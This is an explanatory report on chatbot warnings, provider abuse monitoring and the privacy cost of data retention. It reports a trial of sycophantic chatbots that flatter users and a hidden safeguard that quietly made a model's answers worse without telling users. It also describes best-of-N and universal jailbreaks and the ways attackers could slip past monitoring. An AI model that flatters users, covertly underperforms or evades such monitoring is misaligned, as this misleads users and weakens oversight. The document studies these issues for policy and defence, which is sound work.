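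Both versions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, which is what a warning should do. But only 35% of the people who never saw the AI's answers got those same questions wrong, so uncertain wording undid some of the harm from bad answers but left much of it. The wording might work better in a real product, because the researchers added it whether or not the answer was right. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong would give people more useful information.

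Confidence labels are a more compact way to give the same information. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Most of the screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, using labels, percentages or words. On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right and wrong answers were also rated 3.77 and 3.62, so the model's stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The effect of stated confidence did not differ clearly between right and wrong answers, so labels like these would slightly mislead people whenever the model was confident and wrong.

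Users disagree about what a chatbot's "confidence" means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the label was meant to prompt users to check.

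### Warning people about flattery

Some harmful answers contain no factual mistake that a user could look up. Such answers can come from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also added that this harms relationships and well-being.

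The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot a little less and think it less objective. But these labels didn't reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and repair the relationship.

The labels' effects on trust in the chatbot and on its influence may differ less than the title implies. The stronger labels reduced trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Their effect on people's belief that they were right was 0.08 or 0.09 in the helpful direction, and could plausibly have been as large as 0.20. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though it gives little reason to expect a large one.

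### Reminders on companion chatbots

New York and California require reminders on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), applies to users of any age. At the start of an interaction, the operator must tell the user that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would see one notice a day.

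California's law, SB 243, is narrower for adults. Operators must tell them that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. For users the operator knows to be minors, LegiScan's *Bill Text* sets out a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. (The law also covers referrals to crisis lines, which come up again in a later section with the Raine lawsuit.)

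Alex Bores, a New York legislator, explained the reasoning for disclaimers in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know an AI companion is not human but start to treat it as if it were, and he thinks an interruption can stop some of them from becoming attached. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) goes further, calling for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations.

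Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, think it is a mistake to assume that users who remember a chatbot isn't human won't become attached to it. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support this idea. Campos-Castillo added that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human repeats the reason they became attached.

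Some researchers argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their concern that a lonely user might be distressed to hear that a companion isn't human. In the most extreme cases, they warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations.

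Their article is a commentary, and one message cannot show that reminders cause such thoughts. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues fits their doubts about the benefits, since the banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The trial can't settle whether reminders cause harm, because the participants were adults in a single short conversation, a banner does not interrupt the conversation, and the researchers did not measure distress or attachment over time.

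Nobody has shown that the measure both states require helps users, or measured its risks in the people most likely to see it. California's additional advice to minors to take a break may be more useful, because it gives them something to do and doesn't tell a lonely teenager anything painful about the companion, but researchers would need to test it separately.

### The product and its small print

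Chatbot warnings appear alongside a product that gives the opposite impression. A screenshot published by WUWM (2026) shows the words "ask anything" on ChatGPT's home screen and a line mentioning the terms at the bottom of the page. Chatbot answers are also fluent and usually sound confident. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

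A chatbot's personal tone may matter as much as its fluency. In the sycophancy trial, none of the labels changed how far people felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings, which a banner about the chatbot's reliability doesn't address. They propose changing the model instead, for instance so that it asks questions or offers several points of view before siding with the user.

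Warnings that work can also make the product less attractive. In the medical search experiment, first-person doubt lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The stronger sycophancy labels made people less likely to want to return, and all three changes that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful. A company that wants people to come back thus has a commercial reason to prefer a small standing notice, which deters few users because it has little effect on them.

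### Do more accurate models need fewer warnings?

A developer could reply that disclaimers have become rarer because models have become better. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of -0.64. That doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because accuracy improved, since newer models tend to differ from older ones in both respects. The argument still has some force, because if a model is right 98 times in 100, 98 of every 100 warnings are unnecessary, and users will probably learn to ignore them. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, but including one every time would make the disclaimers on serious cases easier to miss.

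Better accuracy also helps users directly. In the medical search experiment, seeing a right answer raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points compared with having no AI, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about 32. If those effects held whatever the AI's accuracy, it would have to be right about 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it. No warning in these trials came close to removing the harm from a wrong answer, so a developer that can make its model more accurate should do that first.

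People can still make mistakes when the model they use is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. The conversation itself can cause users to do worse than the model, for example if they leave out an important symptom. A notice that the model may be wrong wouldn't help a user who had done that, but a model that asked about the symptom might.

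People may also fail to catch the mistakes that remain. *The Decision to Verify* cites another study in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. Someone who has had months of good answers has even less reason to check the next one.

More accurate models therefore need fewer general warnings but still need specific ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in three areas where telling people what kinds of mistake an AI tended to make helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. The clinic could do the same for its patients, but it or the developer would first have to test the model, because patients can't work out where it is weak.

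## How do providers detect forbidden use?

Warnings and usage policies don't stop someone who ignores them, so providers also use software and human reviewers to check requests and outputs for breaches of the usage policy. Much of this *abuse monitoring* relies on *classifiers*, programs that score the likelihood that a request, an output or a whole account breaches the policy. Together, OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages, policies and regulatory reports give a fair picture of what can happen to a request.

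### One request, step by step

The user from earlier asks a model to scan a block of network addresses for machines with security holes. Before she types anything, the provider's payment and login records may show a stolen card, an automated sign-up or a banned customer's return, all of which Anthropic forbids. But a new account with a valid card passes this step whatever its owner intends.

Next, classifiers check the request. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude.ai as Claude models that the company has instructed or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

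Providers can check more than the user's own words. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. A web page about malware could therefore trigger a block if the model opens it. Providers also check the model's answers. Anthropic can cut off an answer partway through, and OpenAI may hold one back while it runs further checks, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

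When a user uploads a picture, the provider can compare it with known images of child sexual abuse. A program reduces the file to a *hash*, a short code that identifies it, and searches a database for the same code. Anthropic does this for images uploaded to its own products, and OpenAI lists hash-matching among its methods. A match is strong evidence because nobody has to interpret the picture, but the method can't recognise an image whose hash isn't in the database.

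The provider can then consider the account's recent history. In a help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that after many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, it may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends, even on other subjects. On the API, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

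People review some of what the software flags, along with complaints from other users. They sometimes find that reported content breaks a different rule from the one in the complaint, or none, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. A reviewer can take more time and read more context than a classifier, but may still be unable to tell who owns the network.

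If a reviewer confirms that an account has breached the policy, investigators can look for other accounts linked to it. They have to compare accounts to find someone who has spread forbidden activity across several of them. They also have to be careful, since five accounts that share a payment card might belong to one attacker or to five colleagues.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Most flags are wrong even though the classifier is accurate, because harmful conversations are so rare.

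The provider can improve on this with a second check of everything the first one flags. Suppose the second check also catches 95% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations remaining | Harmless conversations remaining | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
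| After the second check | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

At five minutes each, a person could now review the remaining 1,900 or so in about 160 hours. Reviewing everything the first classifier flagged would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

Each stage also misses some harmful conversations. The first classifier misses 50, which nobody will review unless a complaint or the account's history draws attention to them. The second check misses another 48 or so. The human reviewer will also miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. People who check a machine's work often accept its wrong answers, as the medical trials showed.

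The second check filters out false alarms well only if its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. If both tend to mistake crime fiction for a real plan, the second will pass on many of the same false alarms. If it passed on 20% of them instead of 1%, about 20,000 would remain and fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, so two of them may well make some of the same mistakes.

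Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the provider does with a flag. Giving a worse answer in one in every 1,000 harmless conversations is a nuisance, but closing 100,000 innocent accounts to stop 950 harmful conversations would be much worse.

### Blocks and violations

Providers need to separate blocking an answer from judging that an account has broken the rules. Anthropic states in its usage policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation." OpenAI says nearly the same about its safety notices. A real-time filter has to work quickly and on limited evidence, and the provider may set it to block things the rules allow. Before suspending an account, the provider can look at more evidence and should be more certain.

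Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that they blocked almost all biology questions at launch in June 2026 because harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. The filters also had a "safety margin" and by design blocked requests that were very likely harmless, so such a block revealed little about the user.

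Before August, Anthropic's biology classifier might have blocked a clinic's app built on Fable 5 from helping patients understand their lab results, although the usage policy allows this with a clinician's review. That month Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced such blocks by about 85% in its tests.

The companies sometimes blur the distinction themselves. When a cybersecurity filter blocks a request on Anthropic's API, the developer's software receives an explanation. The sample explanation in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* mentions "restrictions on violative cyber content" and a block under the usage policy, which a developer could easily read as an accusation. In its EU report, OpenAI counts warnings under the heading for suspensions, so its suspension figures include people who kept their access.

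Blocks can also affect judgements about accounts, because a provider may treat repeated flags as evidence. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company may occasionally flag legitimate security research and may temporarily remove access from accounts that cross a threshold. A researcher could therefore lose access for a time after a series of false alarms. (A later section covers appeals.) False alarms can also cost money. If Anthropic blocks a request partway through an answer, it charges for the request and for the part of the answer already sent. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, it also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the categories where it has the fewest false positives.

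### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

Users can respond sensibly to a block only if they know about it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, most of the new filters were visible. For example, if a user asked for help with hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The exception was the hidden safeguard mentioned earlier, which made Fable less effective at helping people develop rival AI models. It did not pass these requests to another model, according to mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. The safeguard's methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and lightly retraining it, according to the original system card, as quoted in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some news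 coverage confused this design with its replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests had been going to a less capable model, but Anthropic introduced that design only after the criticism.

Suppose an engineer asked Fable 5 for software to train a model across hundreds of machines, and the result ran slowly. She might blame her instructions, her hardware or the model's ability. She could not know that Anthropic had deliberately limited the answer, so she would have no reason to try another model or tell the company that it had misjudged her. She might even use the bad code. An open refusal would have done her less harm, because she would have known to look elsewhere. A share of 0.03% is small, but it amounts to 30,000 of every 100 million requests. If some of those were false positives, the affected users could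 not have reported them.

Anthropic gave its reasons for hiding the safeguard in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people who probe it to learn what triggers it. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. These are real advantages, because a notice that helps an honest user also helps someone testing the filter. But they don't outweigh the harm to a user who relies on an answer without knowing the company has made it worse. Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It announced that these requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason.

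Making the safeguard visible left open whether Anthropic should have it. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier AI work and give everyone else access. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. In the revised system card, Anthropic argues that enforcing the ban through classifiers avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break it.

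People who use Fable 5 and 5.1 in Anthropic's apps now see which model answered, and can choose to have the conversation pause after a blocked request instead of switching models. The notice showing which model answered doesn't tell them whether Anthropic suspects them of breaking its usage policy. They may learn that only from a warning, or when the company slows or ends their access.

### Misuse that shows only over many requests

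Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. A letter telling a customer about a new bank account is ordinary business correspondence. If one user account is used to write 400 such letters in an afternoon, in the names of 400 unrelated companies, fraud becomes much more likely. Similarly, someone who wants to *distil* a model, which means training another model on its answers, may ask only ordinary customer questions, but in enormous numbers.

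A provider has to keep records to see such patterns. Anthropic retains traffic to its most capable models for 30 days (the next section covers the privacy drawbacks), partly to find attacks spread across many requests. For customers whose prompts it doesn't keep, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests, presumably because it has less history to examine.

Records also help a provider catch people who get past its filters. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic says it is likely impossible to prevent every *universal jailbreak*, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards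 one in a brief test.

Providers can also use an account's history to reduce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations at random, a user who has 100 harmless conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. A provider that waits for a third flag before acting will therefore avoid acting against almost all ordinary users.

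But a classifier's mistakes tend to fall on the same users. A *penetration tester*, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, has many conversations that resemble an attacker's. If the classifier is wrong about one of them, it will probably be wrong about others, and the flags will accumulate. Judging users by their accumulated flags therefore works worst for specialists whose work is hardest to judge. It also does little to catch someone who asks only one harmful question.

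### Requests that come through an app

API traffic is harder to judge because many people may share one account. The clinic's patients all reach the model through the clinic's software. The provider may receive thousands of medical questions a day, and if 50 of them are worrying, it can't tell whether they came from 50 patients or from one.

OpenAI asks deployers to attach a *safety identifier*, a code that stays the same for each end user, to every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises hashing the user's username or email address to create this code, so that the company can link a user's requests without learning who they are. For visitors who haven't logged in, the deployer can use a code for the session.

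Identifiers also affect who gets punished. When suspicious cybersecurity activity on an account crosses OpenAI's threshold, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if the deployer has sent no identifiers. If the deployer has sent them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Companies that provide access to other companies' models can forward the identifiers, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

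OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, so this part of its monitoring is a user-side measure that works only if the clinic's engineers learn about identifiers and add them. The clinic must also stop blocked patients from opening new accounts. Mistakes can be hard to correct, because OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier it has blocked for what it considers a clear violation.

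A provider can use an identifier to tell that the same person sent two requests, but not whether she is a nurse or a patient. The clinic knows, so the provider may need to ask the clinic when it notices something worrying.

The patient also depends on the clinic to learn why she got no answer. By default, Anthropic's API returns a refusal with a category rather than switching to another model, and the clinic's software determines what she sees. If the app displays only "something went wrong", she is in much the same position as the engineer who wasn't told that Fable 5 had limited her.

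### Verified access for security and biology

The verification programmes mentioned earlier relax the filters for specialists the provider has vetted. Anthropic's programme for security work has had three tiers since October 2026, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
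| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

The higher tiers require more evidence. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must document its security programme and experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. According to the October version of the programme's help page, Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

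Approval covers an organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission to use its access to serve customers. A security firm can apply to have its staff run Claude on a client's network and deliver a report. It can't yet offer a product in which clients prompt the model themselves, which would again leave Anthropic with users it knows little about.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, also has tiers. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised ones. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports 2,000 approved organisations. Both companies' usage policies still apply to verified users, and Anthropic bans extortion and "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. An approved attacker would presumably not state malicious intent, so Anthropic still has to monitor verified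 accounts. Its programme requires human review of automated flags by default.

Verification also makes an account more valuable to a thief, who would also get its relaxed filters. The attacker in Anthropic's misuse report used a stolen API key. Anthropic now requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

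Biology has similar programmes. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI offers less restricted access to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety, security and planned work. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A scientist at a small laboratory with no such agreement may face those safeguards even if her project is harmless.

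## What does abuse monitoring cost in privacy?

A provider can notice that one account has written 400 fraudulent letters only if it keeps the letters, or some record of them, long enough to compare them. It can't know in advance which letters will matter, so it keeps everyone's. These may contain a patient's symptoms, a bank's unpublished accounts or a lawyer's advice to a client. While the provider holds them, its staff, a thief or a court may read them.

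### What providers keep, and who may read it

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of most of what API customers send and receive, along with its classifiers' results, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features also store data they need to work, such as saved conversations, which can remain until the customer deletes them.

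Customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption. Under *modified abuse monitoring*, OpenAI leaves their prompts and responses out of the logs. *Zero data retention* does the same and also stops the main text features from saving conversations. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives. In return for either exemption, the customer takes responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. The clinic could get more privacy for its patients this way, but it would have to do more of the work of preventing misuse.

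Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for a person to check, because the law requires it to report such material. Some features, including fine-tuning, aren't eligible. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model and apply one of two alternatives. With "Private Retention", it stores the customer's content encrypted and keeps staff from reading it unless the law requires otherwise. With "Safety Retention", which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

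Both options can cover patient records if the clinic has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum. Under Safety Retention, someone at OpenAI might therefore read a patient's message asking about a lethal dose. The notice goes to the clinic, so the patient would find out only if the clinic told her. When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong, so many of the messages that staff read will come from people who broke no rules.

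Consumers have fewer choices. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps consumers' chats, and it can keep flagged material much longer than the rest. In 2025, its published limits were two years for flagged prompts and outputs and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Anthropic could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation that might have shown it was a false alarm.

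When customers use a model through a cloud company, that company, rather than the model's developer, may keep their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, must turn on data retention to use Anthropic's most capable models, but the retained data stays with Amazon.

### The retention dispute of 2026

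Until June 2026, a business with a zero-retention agreement could use any Claude model without Anthropic keeping its prompts. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this for "Covered Models", which it considers a substantial step up in capability and potential harm from misuse. It would keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days. Businesses could keep zero retention for older models, but had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

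Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example it gives is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting past the filters, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Its other examples are espionage by governments and campaigns to steal data and extort the victims.

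The first example supports keeping prompts less strongly than the other two. A provider could discard the text and keep only a count of each account's blocked requests, since 299 blocks in an hour would be suspicious enough. In a spying campaign, the filters may block nothing, because each request looks like ordinary work. The provider then needs the content, or a good summary of it, to see what the requests have in common.

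Anthropic had commissioned an internal report on how changes to retention could improve its safeguards, and its leadership received it on 29 March, according to the company's safety roadmap. Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that its business could suffer if competitors didn't follow.

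Customers objected to retention, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, accepted the security argument but still found retention difficult to accommodate. A bank that adds a company to the list of those holding its data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts. Other rules limit who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal advice or drug safety reports.

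By default, no Anthropic employee could read retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. These controls make abuse by Anthropic's staff less likely, but they don't help a law firm that has a duty to keep any outsider from reading the file, even a well-supervised reviewer.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests but leaves the content with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions that some other recent models required data retention, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the rival with that requirement. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said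 that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer.

That description of Anthropic was soon out of date. On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also leaves the content with the customer. The announcement may not have been a response to OpenAI's preview, since Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was developing such a system.

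OpenAI began introducing its system in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic opened a public beta of its system on 23 November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's and Google's, with Microsoft's still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

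In the meantime, Anthropic lets some eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal applications, though it can withdraw this option. The clinic's app is for patients, so it would probably not qualify. Anthropic would then keep the patients' questions for 30 days unless the clinic adopted the new system.

### How the two new systems work

The two systems follow much the same steps. The table draws on the companies' descriptions, Convective's reading of OpenAI's guide for engineers, and accounts of Anthropic's beta by Metz and by Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

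| Step | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to store | Exchanges that a classifier picks out, plus a sample of others | Prompts and responses |
| Storing it | In the customer's cloud storage for 30 days | In the customer's cloud storage for 30 days |
| Holding the encryption keys | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer, if it turns on its own keys |
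| Scanning for patterns | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, sometimes run by the cloud company |
| Alerting the provider | Category and severity of the risk | An alert and data about the case, without the text |
| Reading the flagged text | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to have Claude write attack tools a piece at a time. Each request looks like the bank's usual programming work. Anthropic's software scans the stored requests together, detects that they fit an attack, and creates what the company calls a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm and the reference numbers of the suspicious transcripts. The bank's security team looks up those transcripts and finds that nobody at the bank wrote them. Anthropic knows that something is wrong with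 the account but not what the bank or the thief typed.

Even when a customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's software can still read the text, because it has to decrypt the text before it can recognise an attack. In OpenAI's older system for customer-held keys, for example, OpenAI needs the customer's permission to encrypt and decrypt. Holding the keys gives the customer real protection, since it can record each use of them and cut off access. But the customer must still trust that the scanning software does only what the provider has described and sends out nothing beyond the alert.

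The provider has to trust the customer as well. OpenAI relies on customers not to delete records before the 30 days are up, and Anthropic relies on the customer's security team to read the transcripts competently and report honestly. A bank has good reason to report honestly when the culprit is a thief or a dishonest employee. A company set up as a front for hackers has the opposite incentive, and it would learn from the alert which of its activities had attracted attention. Both providers can still act on the alert without seeing the text, and they decide which customers are eligible, so their reliance on customers is probably less of a problem among large banks than it would be if they offered the systems to everyone.

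Small businesses have a different problem, a shortage of security staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that a customer's own security staff must now deal with the alerts. A large bank has people on duty at night to do this, but the clinic may have one engineer, who would also have to work out whether an alert about dangerous drugs means misuse or a pharmacist doing her job. The clinic would then be responsible for part of a safeguard that Anthropic used to run entirely.

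OpenAI's choice of what to store could also cause it to miss attacks. If every request in an attack looks harmless, the classifier is unlikely to select any of them, and detection depends on the sample. If the system sampled 1% of requests at random and an attack took 200, it would have an 87% chance of storing at least one, but on average it would store only two, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. Convective's account doesn't include the real sampling rate. A higher rate would capture more of an attack's requests, but it would also store more messages from patients.

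Neither system can easily connect misuse spread over several customers. If a thief divided the work among keys stolen from five banks, the providers could compare five alerts, but the text would be in five separate stores that the providers can't read. A campaign could also last longer than the records are kept. Anthropic analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but does not disclose its length. Help Net Security notes that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

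### Clio and summaries of use

In December 2024, Anthropic published a paper on Clio, another method it developed, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. A Claude model first extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and is instructed to leave out private details. The system groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify someone. An analyst might learn that thousands of people asked for help with wedding speeches without seeing any of the speeches.

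Grouping similar conversations can reveal misuse that nobody was looking for. Anthropic used Clio, its tool for doing this, to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the usage policy. To close those accounts, the company had to trace the grouped conversations back to them. Users' privacy therefore depends partly on Anthropic's rules about when its staff may trace conversations to accounts.

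The rule against small groups protects individuals, but it also hides dangerous ones. If one person asks how to make a nerve agent more lethal, his conversation won't form a group large enough for an analyst to see. Clio also left out customers with zero retention. Clio is better at discovering a new kind of fraud, for which Anthropic could then build a classifier, than at finding a particular attacker. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have nearly the opposite strengths, since they examine one customer's traffic closely and give the provider very little detail about it.

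### Courts and governments

Courts can demand stored chats even from a provider that has promised not to read them. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The order applied until late September and did not cover API customers with zero data retention, whose chats OpenAI did not store. OpenAI also had to hand over 20 million chats in the case, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* recounts. It was to remove identifying details first, but a person can describe her marriage or her illness in enough detail for a friend to recognise her.

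Those users had not broken any rule, and the dispute wasn't about them. Their chats became evidence because they existed.

Governments ask for much less, though their requests are increasing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for January to June 2026, and the company's report on government requests covers the previous six months.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
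|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment data | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and outputs | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, affecting 84 accounts, and to one of the 10 emergency requests. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. They exclude demands under American national security law, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for the second half of 2025).

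Zero data retention would do little about the largest group of requests, which seek names and payment records, because it covers only prompts and outputs. It does protect that content, since OpenAI can't hand over what it has deleted. The two new systems keep the content, but in the customer's storage. An investigator who wants a clinic's records would have to go to the clinic, which could at least consult its lawyer before handing anything over. But patients may be no safer from a valid warrant than when OpenAI kept the logs.

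### Identity checks

A provider can sometimes reduce false alarms by verifying who a user is, as programmes for security and biology do. But the provider then has a record that links a security tester's name and employer to her work on attack tools. A thief or a hostile government would find this record more useful than an anonymous chat log.

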